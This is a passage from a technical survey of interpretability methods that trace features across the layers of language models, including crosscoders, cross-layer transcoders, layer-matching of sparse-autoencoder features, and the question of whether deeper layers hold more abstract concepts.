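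The limit on active features may matter too. As later layers add to the residual stream, early content becomes a smaller part of each vector, so the feature for that content can drop out of the top 32 even if the model hasn't erased it. When the researchers allowed more active features, the average feature was active at more layers, up to a point. That fits this explanation, but the count combines all tokens, so it doesn't show at how many layers a feature stays active for any one token.

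### Training on groups of layers

Neighbouring layers may be similar enough to share a dictionary even if distant ones are not. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the vectors for the same token at different layers of three Pythia models. They left out the last layer, which behaves differently because it is so close to the output. Among the remaining layers, the average angle between the two most dissimilar was 81° to 86°, which is nearly perpendicular.

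They then grouped neighbouring layers by similarity and trained one SAE per group. To choose the number of groups, they took the largest angle within each group, averaged these over the groups, and used the fewest groups that kept the average below 36°. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia this gave six groups: layers 0–1, 2–4, 5–8, 9–10, 11–12 and 13–14.

This reduced the computation by 43% to 54%, while the share of unexplained variance rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. One SAE for all the layers gave the worst reconstructions. That seems to conflict with Lawson and colleagues' results, but their multi-layer SAEs were trained on a billion tokens at every layer, whereas each of Ghilardi and colleagues' SAEs was trained on a billion vectors in total. The dictionaries in *Group-SAE* were also smaller, with 16 features per dimension instead of 64.

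Within a group, features tended to peak at one layer and spread to its neighbours, with more spread in early layers and in larger models. Labels for the grouped SAEs predicted feature activity about as well as labels for single-layer ones. Ghilardi and colleagues cite the belief that deeper layers learn more abstract features as one reason for grouping neighbouring layers, but they don't test it.

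### Choosing a layer for each token

In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether features were low-level or high-level. They used one SAE for layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B and a small component called a router. For each token, the router adds up the vectors from all nine layers, scores each layer, and passes only the highest-scoring layer's vector to the SAE.

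The router gave most weight to the layers at the two ends of this range. Shi and colleagues say this is consistent with low-level features in early layers and high-level ones in later layers. In their examples, features for units of weight and the Olympics peak in the shallower layers, while features for "more X than Y" and for doing everything possible peak in the deeper ones. But the router's weights only show which layers were selected, and they would be the same if both ends contained the same kinds of feature.

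GPT-4o sorted samples of 100 features into low-level, high-level and unclear, using definitions close to those from the BERT study. Human annotators put nearly the same percentage of features in each category. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o's labels are reliable, because the totals could match even if the annotators and GPT-4o disagreed about many individual features. The categories also separate words from patterns more than concrete things from abstract ones. For example, a feature for the day or month in written dates counts as high-level, while one that covers both "flourish" and "thrive" counts as low-level.

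With 64 active features, the routed SAE scored 22.3% higher on interpretability than the baseline SAEs. A version without a learned router, which gave every layer the same chance, also scored above the single-layer SAEs, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from using several layers. The single-layer SAEs used only layer 11, and the shared dictionary may have scored higher partly because it included more word-level features from earlier layers, which are often easier to label. The router picks one layer per token, so it can't show whether a feature stays active from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't yet well suited to finding features that span layers.

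A pooled dictionary also doesn't distinguish between information that a layer computes and information it receives from earlier layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) separate the two by fitting a linear map with an offset from one layer to a later one, then training the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. They designed this method for experiments that change several layers at once, but it could also help researchers study abstraction. If abstract features were more common in the unpredicted part than in the full vectors, that would be better evidence that deeper layers build abstract concepts rather than just passing them on.

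## Crosscoders, whose features span several layers

A dictionary with one fixed direction per feature can fail to detect a concept at some layers if the model represents it differently at different depths. A crosscoder instead gives each feature a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They call the work preliminary, closer to results shared at a lab meeting than to a full paper.

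### One activation, many directions

For each token, a crosscoder reads the vectors from several layers and produces a single list of feature activations, z. It then rebuilds every layer's vector from that one list:

z = ReLU(Σ E(ℓ)x(ℓ) + c)

x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ)z + b(ℓ)

The sum runs over the layers. Each layer ℓ has its own encoder E(ℓ), decoder D(ℓ) and offset b(ℓ), but all layers share z. Training makes this loss small:

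loss = Σ ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ z(i) Σ ‖d(i, ℓ)‖

Here d(i, ℓ) is the decoder direction of feature i at layer ℓ. A feature's penalty is its activation times the total length of its directions. If a feature has an activation of 2 and directions of length 1, 1 and 0.5 at three layers, its penalty is 2 × 2.5 = 5, leaving out λ. Three separate SAE features with the same activation and those lengths would also have a total penalty of 5, so merging them does not lower the penalty.

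If the penalty treated the three directions as one long vector, that vector's length would be √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5, and the merged feature's penalty would be only 3. Lindsey and colleagues instead used the sum of the lengths, which keeps the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs and is suited to finding features that belong to only some layers.

In a crosscoder, features at two layers count as the same if they are active on the same inputs, whereas in the pooled dictionaries of Yun and colleagues they must have the same direction. If "Robert" had perpendicular directions at layers 2 and 9, a multi-layer SAE would need two features for it, while a crosscoder would need only one.

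This definition can treat different concepts as one if they are active on the same inputs. Suppose layer 2 represents the name "Robert", and layer 9 represents "a surname comes next" whenever that name appears. A crosscoder could put both in one feature, because their activations would be identical.

### Thirteen features or three

The main benefit of a crosscoder is that it can represent a feature once even if the feature spans several layers. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which two features are present in the residual stream at five successive layers. The MLPs at the third and fourth of these layers combine them into a third feature, which persists at the fifth. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, most of them copies of a feature from the layer before, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

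In this example, two layers build the third feature together, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Every MLP adds its output to the same running sum, so neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each supplying part of a feature. An SAE trained on the earlier of the two layers would find only a partial version of the feature.

Copies also turn up in real dictionaries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, including crosscoders that each cover four layers. To save compute, they tried to start each crosscoder from features of existing single-layer SAEs, but their selection included features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by going through the layers in order and, each time they picked a feature, excluding its closest match in the later layers.

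### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They first rescaled each layer's vectors so that every layer counted about equally.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than the SAEs. This is good evidence that the layers share a lot of structure, since a crosscoder can save features only by using the same feature for several layers. But each crosscoder feature has an encoder and a decoder direction at all 18 layers, so training it takes about 18 times as much compute as training an SAE feature. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

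The crosscoder did best when the researchers counted active features across the whole model. An SAE feature that reappears at ten layers counts ten times, while its crosscoder equivalent counts once. By this measure, the crosscoder described the model's activity far more compactly than the SAEs did.

A plot of the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen features across the layers shows where each feature is present. Most lengths peaked at one layer and fell on either side. A few fell abruptly, but many fell slowly and stayed substantial at most or all layers. A slow rise could mean that several layers build a feature together, or that one layer produces it and the next ones amplify it.

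The layer where a crosscoder feature peaks gives it a rough depth, which features in a multi-layer SAE often lack. Lindsey and colleagues could have used this depth to test whether features that peak later are more abstract, but they did not systematically study what the features mean. They report only an informal impression that features peaking at a given layer resemble those of an SAE trained on that layer.

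In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each feature reads from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones, so information from later layers can't influence the feature. In tests, this version needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as an unrestricted crosscoder. The crosscoders in *Gemma Scope 2* are weakly causal.

### Directions that drift

Because a crosscoder feature can have a different direction at each layer, researchers can measure how much the direction changes. In a random sample of 36 features, most directions were much more similar from layer to layer than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. The amount of drift varied a lot between features. Some kept a stable direction wherever they were present, while one persisted through the whole model as its direction changed rapidly.

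This helps explain why features in multi-layer SAEs switch off so often. Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to correct for drift, and it helped only modestly, but it applies the same map to every feature in a layer. If features drift in different ways, as they seem to here, no single map could correct them all.

Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders as a way to distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. Drift makes this harder because a new direction might carry the same concept or, as in the surname example, a different one that is active on the same tokens. Telling which would require testing separately what the feature does at each layer.

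### What a single MLP adds

The crosscoder paper's most direct evidence about abstraction comes from an experiment on one MLP. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before the MLP and on the output that the MLP adds to it. The encoder took only the residual stream as input, but the decoder was trained to reconstruct both.

They then compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions. The features fell into three clear groups. Some were present only before the MLP, some both before it and in its output, and some only in its output, which means the MLP had computed them.

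Because the encoder took only the earlier vectors as input, the researchers could work out which existing features produced each new feature. They calculated the dot product of the new feature's encoder direction and each existing feature's decoder direction, then weighted it by how active the existing feature was.

The new feature often represented a more abstract concept, and its strongest inputs represented specific instances of it. For example, one new feature fires on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its inputs fires on specific words of this kind in specific contexts.

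This finding is what researchers would hope to see if layers build abstract features from concrete ones. Unlike a comparison between early and late dictionaries, it shows a general feature alongside the narrower ones that feed into it. But Lindsey and colleagues call the finding anecdotal. They give one example and don't say how many new features they examined or what share were more general than their inputs.

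There is also no reason for every new feature to be more general. The uniqueness feature works roughly like an "or", since it fires if any one of its inputs is strong enough. In the example with 13 features, the third feature is an "and" of the other two, so it fires on fewer inputs than either. A feature for "Robert" in talk about families would also be an "and". MLPs can compute both, and the balance between them would determine whether features become broader on average.

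A list of strongest inputs also simplifies what an MLP does. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines a small story-writing model in which several features usually contribute to the same neuron, with the largest supplying only about 30% of the total on average. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the middle layer recovered 10% of that layer's contribution to the model's predictions. So even if "special" is among the strongest inputs to a new feature, many weaker inputs may matter too.

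The single-MLP experiment also suggests one cause of drift. Many features were present both before the MLP and in its output, but their directions in the two places were only weakly similar. The MLP seems to change the direction of many features while leaving their meaning largely unchanged.

### Most features depend on one or two layers

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that decoder lengths make crosscoder features look more widely spread than they are. A decoder length shows how much a feature helps to rebuild a layer. To find out which layers a feature depends on, they set one layer's input to zero at a time and recorded how much the feature's activation changed:

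S(ℓ) = average of |z − z without layer ℓ| / z

functional coherence = ΣS(ℓ) / largest S(ℓ)

With eight layers, the score runs from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. Suppose removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing another changes it by 50%, and removing any one of the other six changes it by 5%. The score is then (0.8 + 0.5 + 6 × 0.05) / 0.8 = 2. "Norm coherence" uses the same ratio with decoder lengths in place of S.

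Researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. In standard crosscoders, average norm coherence was above 7 but functional coherence was only about 2, so a typical feature helped to reconstruct nearly every layer while depending on only one or two.

Demou and colleagues see this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. They propose two changes, which together make a "factorised masked crosscoder". The first concerns how the crosscoder stores its directions. A standard crosscoder learns each layer's directions independently. Theirs builds every entry of the encoder from three small matrices:

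E(j, i, ℓ) = Tr(A(j) B(i) C(ℓ))

A depends on the position j in the vector, B on the feature i, and C on the layer ℓ, and Tr adds up the diagonal of their product. The decoder works the same way. Because the layers share A and B, adjusting either one to help at one layer also changes the feature's directions at the others.

The other change is masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero for each token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favours features that can read several.

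Factorising alone didn't raise functional coherence, but adding masking roughly doubled it. The features at the two extremes look very different, as these examples from Gemma 2 2B show.

| What the feature fires on | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy, such as "pleaded" | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Negative words, such as "regret" and "gruesome" | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
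| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Short fragments of words | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Closing brackets and similar marks | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score how strongly each feature represented a shared meaning and how strongly it represented a surface pattern. A feature counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface pattern, and as surface if the reverse was true, but many features fit neither category.

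| Model | Standard: semantic | Standard: surface | Factorised and masked: semantic | Factorised and masked: surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The new crosscoders had 3 to 13 times as many semantic features. They also had more surface features in three of the four models, so part of the gain came from having more features that the judge could classify. Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always distinguish semantic from surface features reliably, especially when words share both a grammatical role and a meaning. The results come from one training run per model.

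Reconstruction also improved, with squared error 25% to 50% lower than in standard crosscoders, although in Gemma it was still higher than in single-layer SAEs.

The digit feature's functional coherence score of 1.0 means that the crosscoder reads the information from one layer, not that only one layer represents digits. A token's starting vector already shows whether it is a digit, and that information can stay in the residual stream through every layer. Reading one layer is enough when the information is equally clear in all of them. Every feature in a weakly causal crosscoder would score 1.0 by design, including those that help to rebuild many layers.

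### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders trained on the residual stream describe everything in it, including content that a layer merely passes on. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what that MLP adds. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it this way:

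z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)z(1) + D(2→ℓ)z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)z(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. D(1→ℓ) holds the directions that layer-1 features write at layer ℓ. Researchers can replace the model's MLPs with these predictions and trace how features influence each other.

The main advantage of cross-layer transcoders is shorter chains of features. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the input to the predicted word had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders with the same total number of features. On "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written with colons, separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features at layer 1. Cross-layer features also scored higher on two automated measures of interpretability.

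In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other over several layers. The shorter path in the cross-layer version omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the shorter path misrepresents it.

The sparsity penalty may encourage such shortcuts. It treats all of a feature's decoder directions as one long vector, which Lindsey and colleagues decided against. In the earlier example, that lowered the penalty for three directions from 5 to 3. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by using one feature to detect something early and write it to many later layers, even if the model works it out in stages.

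A cross-layer transcoder assigns each feature to exactly one layer, the one where the transcoder can first detect the feature's inputs. The model may not represent the concept until a later layer. Counting abstract features by layer to relate abstraction to depth could therefore give totals that are too high in early layers and too low in late ones.

Cross-layer transcoders need a lot of computing resources, which has also limited research with them. A 16-layer model needs 136 sets of decoder directions, one for each pair of reading and writing layers, compared with 16 for separate transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and the training data would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. *Gemma Scope 2* includes cross-layer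 transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### Replacing features with a fixed set of codes

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links two layers differently. Its method, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each word's vector at a lower layer to one of 400 codes. A small transformer then uses these codes to predict the vectors four layers higher. The transformer also receives the lower-layer vectors, so the codes don't have to carry every detail.

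An SAE describes a word with dozens of active features, while CLVQ-VAE uses exactly one code. Using one code avoids splitting a concept over several features, but it also means "Robert" can't be coded as both a male first name and part of a theme about families. Most codes cover many words, largely because there are only 400 codes for a whole collection of text.

The codes depend on context. The word "entertainment" usually gets one code in negative movie reviews and another in positive ones. Of the words assigned to the first code, 91% come from negative reviews, and of those assigned to the second, 97% come from positive reviews. These codes might represent how a critic uses the word, or just the sentiment of the whole review. Two of the four language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had extra training on the same classification tasks, which would tend to spread the review's sentiment to every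 word in it.

To test whether the codes matter, Garg and colleagues found the word with the most influence on each prediction and removed its code's direction from the vector for the whole text. They measured how well a separate classifier could still identify the text's category. Across the 12 combinations of four models and three tasks, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in the classifier's performance in five, clustering in three, a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each.

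The best way to judge the value of a second layer is to compare CLVQ-VAE with its single-layer version. CLVQ-VAE did better in 9 of 12 cases, but several of the differences were tiny. The largest drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, accuracy fell from 88% to 6%. Erasing the sentiment would have left it near 50%, so the removal must have reversed most of the classifier's answers.

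People found the codes fairly easy to read. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 movie-review sentences, without the sentences themselves, and guessed how the model had classified each one. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. This shows that the codes track positive and negative sentiment, but the study didn't test whether linking two layers helped, because the annotators didn't see codes from the single-layer version.

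### Does spanning layers go with abstraction?

Using one feature for several layers clearly reduces duplication. There is much weaker evidence that features spanning more layers are also more abstract, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

Demou and colleagues' examples are the best evidence for a link, but they come from the two ends of the scale. The counts of semantic features compare a standard crosscoder with one that has both changes, and only masking raised functional coherence. There is no count for the version without masking, so the extra semantic features could come from better directions rather than wider reading.

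Their other main test does separate the two changes. For each of six classification tasks, they picked the single best feature in a dictionary. The tasks were to identify a person's profession, a news topic, a review's sentiment, a product category, a human language and a programming language. Most of these tasks depend on more than individual words. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

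| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorising produced the whole gain, and masking partly reduced it. In Pythia-410M, stronger masking raised functional coherence to about 4 but lowered F1 by up to 14 points. This suggests that features that draw on more layers are not generally better at detecting topics and sentiment.

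Some features that span many layers are quite specific. The Copenhagen features in *Circuit Tracing* represent one city, and they replaced a seven-step chain.

There may still be a weaker link between how abstract a feature is and how many layers it draws on. A digit is equally easy to detect at any layer, while a concept such as "supernatural beings" may be hard to detect at any single layer but easier when the encoder combines several. Researchers could test this by rating a random sample of features from one dictionary for abstractness and comparing the ratings with the features' functional coherence. They would also need to check how common each feature is, because digits and brackets occur far more often than supernatural beings. Even a clear result would not show how deep in the model abstract features appear.

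## Matching features between layers

A crosscoder links features across layers as it trains, but most published dictionaries cover only one layer each, so researchers who want to follow a concept across layers have to match features after training. They can pair features that fire on the same tokens or have similar decoder directions, or search for the one-to-one pairing that fits best overall. Matched pairs can show whether a particular feature becomes broader or narrower with depth, which can't be seen in averages over whole layers.

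### Features that fire together

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used separate SAEs, each with 24,576 features, for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They ran the model on 10 million tokens and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about six billion pairs in all.

They used four measures. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier one fires when the later one does. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. Pearson correlation also accounts for how strongly they fire. Suppose an earlier feature fires on 1,000 of the 10 million tokens, and both features always fire at full strength.

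| Change in the later layer | Where the later feature fires | Sufficiency | Necessity | Jaccard | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrower | 200 of those tokens | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Broader | All 1,000 and 4,000 others | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Only sufficiency and necessity distinguish narrowing from broadening.

Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through if its Pearson correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. Many features meet this strict standard, probably because the residual stream carries their directions forward. But more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers.

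One feature that passes through responds to panic, and its correlation from each layer to the next stays between 0.96 and 0.99 from layer 0 to layer 5. Its labels vary much more, from "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 to one about a sense of urgency or crisis at layer 4. The feature hardly changes between these layers, but someone who read only the labels would think that a feature for a word had become a feature for a theme.

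A feature with no counterpart might still be in the model but missing from the next layer's dictionary. To check, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to rebuild, and measured how much of it lay along the missing feature's old direction. They found no sign of the missing features there and suggest that these may have split or merged. The test can't detect a feature whose direction has changed, so drift could explain some of the losses.

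### Features that become narrower

Some features in later layers behave roughly like logic gates. A layer-2 feature for Estonia resembles an "and" gate because it almost never fires unless two layer-1 features also do, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A layer-2 feature for the word "currently" resembles an "or" gate because it fires almost every time either of two layer-1 features for current events does.

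Each measurement establishes only one of the two conditions that define a gate. High necessity shows that the Estonia feature needs both inputs, but the feature might still stay off on some tokens where both are active. High sufficiency shows that either input is enough to activate the "currently" feature, but that feature might also fire when neither input is active.

A feature that combines earlier features with "or" is broader than its inputs, and one that combines them with "and" is narrower, so a model that uses both need not become more general with depth. Balcells and colleagues found several features that became more specialised. One at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 fires mainly on evidence in court. In another pair, the layer 5 feature fires on "special" in several contexts, while the layer 7 feature fires on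 "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official.

These examples suggest that features don't simply become more general in later layers, but the court feature is less abstract only in some senses. It covers fewer cases than the general "evidence" feature, but it has to use more of the surrounding text to tell a trial from an experiment, so its nonlocality is probably higher. Its token entropy may barely change, because both features fire on much the same word. The BERT feature for "left" changed similarly when it came to respond only to the verb.

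The examples don't show how common specialisation is, because Balcells and colleagues picked them from groups of related features that a clustering algorithm had found. Some of the specialisation could also come from the dictionaries. If the layer-4 SAE split "evidence" into several features, as the larger Claude dictionaries split San Francisco, the later features would look narrower even if the model's representation hadn't changed.

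Two features firing together does not show that one causes the other. When Balcells and colleagues switched off features in one layer, the effect on each feature in the next layer was only weakly related to how strongly the two features were correlated.

### The best one-to-one pairing

Measuring co-activation takes a lot of text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, avoid this by matching features from the SAEs' weights alone. Their method, SAE Match, treats the next layer's dictionary as the same list of features in a different order and looks for the order that makes this cost smallest:

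cost = Σ ‖d(i, A) − d(π(i), B)‖²

Here d(i, A) is the decoder direction of feature i at layer A, and π(i) is its partner at layer B. The full method adds a similar term for the encoder weights, though using the decoder alone works about as well. Because each feature can have only one partner, the best overall pairing may not match a feature with its closest counterpart. Suppose pairing the "Robert" feature with its closest counterpart gives a mismatch of 1 but leaves the "Henry" feature with a mismatch of 6. If swapping their partners gives each a mismatch of 2, the method will swap them because the total falls from 7 to 4.

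The SAEs in this study use JumpReLU, so each feature fires only above its own threshold, θ. The model's vectors get longer with depth, but the decoder directions have similar lengths at every layer, so the thresholds grow instead. Balagansky and colleagues "fold" the thresholds into the weights before matching by dividing the encoder weights by θ and multiplying the decoder direction by θ.

For example, suppose a feature has a threshold of 4, an activation of 8 and a decoder direction of length 1. After folding, its threshold is 1, its activation is 2 and its direction has length 4. It still contributes a vector of length 8, but the length of its direction now reflects the scale of the layer. Folding made paired features fire together more often and have more similar labels.

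The researchers matched features between layers of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and had GPT-4o mini compare the labels of matched features. In the first layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10. For features that started at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

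The poor matches in early layers don't necessarily mean that early features are short-lived. The SAEs there differ widely in how many features they activate per token, averaging 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's vectors better. Paired features in early layers also fired together more often than their labels would suggest, and labels can differ even when features are nearly identical, as with the panic feature.

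They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the layer's input, passed each activation to the matched feature, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onward, this did little harm to the model's predictions, but reusing the reconstructed input without any matching eventually did about as well. The test therefore shows that neighbouring late layers have similar vectors, but gives much less evidence about whether the individual matches are right.

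A strict pairing also can't represent splitting or merging. If an "evidence" feature splits into three, only one of them can be paired with it. Balagansky and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that future work use more flexible matching.

### Where new features arise

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one rule. They match each feature to whichever earlier feature has the most similar decoder direction, so several later features can share one predecessor. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the closest match in the residual stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output.

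| Similarity to the earlier residual stream | Similarity to the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Carried over and processed by this layer |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Laptev and colleagues checked this reading on four collections of text by testing whether a feature's predecessors were active when the feature was. The similarity scores mostly differed as expected between groups of features with different active predecessors. For instance, features that were active with only an MLP predecessor tended to have high similarity to the MLP output and low similarity to the earlier residual stream.

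In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of features change across the layers in three rough phases. In layers 0 to 5, many features have no active predecessor, so their origin is unclear. The mix of origins is fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, a growing share of features comes from the residual stream. New features from the MLP peak around layer 18.

This suggests that most features in Gemma's last layers come from earlier layers. It fits Lin and colleagues' finding that average nonlocality in the same model stops rising around layers 13 to 16. If so, an abstract feature in a late dictionary may have formed several layers earlier. But the method compares directions and doesn't measure abstractness, so it can't show whether the features that form in the middle layers are the abstract ones.

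The result seems to conflict with the one for GPT-2 Small, where turnover was highest in the later layers. Different matching criteria may explain much of the difference. A court-evidence feature could have nearly the same direction as the general "evidence" feature but fire on a fifth as many tokens. Laptev and colleagues could count it as carried over, but its activations would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the general feature's, far below the threshold of 0.95. GPT-2 Small also has less than half as many layers, so each layer may do a larger share of the computation. Researchers could test the first explanation by applying both criteria to the same dictionaries. They could also match two SAEs trained on the same layer to see how many features go unmatched for reasons unrelated to depth.

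### What counts as new

The residualised SAEs of Poduval and colleagues remove inherited content before training instead of matching features afterwards. Each later SAE learns only the remainder, r, that a linear map from an earlier layer can't predict:

r = x(later) − (A x(earlier) + c)

Here A and c are the map's matrix and offset. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, so content is "new" at layer 12 if a linear map can't predict it from layer 6. It could have arisen at any layer in between. In Gemma 2 9B, the map explained less of the later vector as the gap between layers grew, so more content counts as new when the gap is wider.

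In Pythia, residualised SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the original vectors, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Their decoder directions overlapped less, and classifiers that used only five features were slightly more accurate with residualised SAEs (87.9% against 84.9% in the sparsest dictionaries). Removing the predictable part therefore seems to free some of the dictionary for other useful information. The tests measure reconstruction, classification and targeted edits, and they don't compare how abstract the features are.

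This definition of "new" also differs from what a person might mean by a new concept. If the model only rotates the "Robert" direction between layers, a linear map can capture the rotation, so the change doesn't count as new. But the map uses only the vector at the same position in the text. When attention copies information from "brother" to "Robert", much of that information counts as new at "Robert", even though it was already present one word earlier.

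General features may be partly missing for a different reason. Suppose a later layer has a feature for male first names that adds up earlier features for "Robert", "Henry" and other names. A linear map can calculate that sum, so the feature counts as old even though it is broader than its inputs. A feature for "Robert" in talk about families requires two conditions at once, which a linear map can only approximate, so part of it counts as new. Later layers may therefore build general features even if a residualised dictionary contains few of them.

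### Neurons with a fixed output

Researchers can compare layers through their neurons, without training or matching dictionaries. An MLP neuron computes one number for each token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They read a neuron's vector with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The lens estimates the average effect of an activation at a given layer on the model's chance of producing each token. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't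 mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them.

This finding and feature drift conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different things. Suppose a neuron at layer 3 writes a vector v for "Robert", and a neuron at layer 6 responds to v by adding a vector w of the same length and at right angles to v. The activations at layer 9 then contain v + w whenever the name appears, so an SAE trained there learns a "Robert" direction whose cosine similarity to v is only 0.71. The feature has drifted, but v is still present, and adding it at any of these layers could have the same effect as before.

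The same process could explain why many features in Lindsey and colleagues' single-MLP experiment had a different direction in the MLP's output. Adding such an output to the stream would change the feature's overall direction but not the meaning of the vector already there.

There would be a real conflict if drift meant that each layer had its own coordinates, so that the same vector had different meanings at different depths. Shone and Dunlap's result is evidence against that view. Weaker evidence comes from the earlier finding that correcting for changes between layers with the tuned lens did little to keep features active for longer. But a vector might have the same effect on the output even if the layers in between use it differently. A more direct test would be to add a drifting crosscoder feature's early direction at a later layer and compare the effect with that of its later direction.

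### The challenge to superposition

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader argument against learned dictionaries in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for unreadable neurons. Some of the best-known evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

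Cammarata also trained versions of this model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If the small networks relied on superposition, their neurons should have combined unrelated things to save space. The result suggests that the breadth of a neuron's concept depends on network size as well as depth, much as the breadth of an SAE feature depends on dictionary size.

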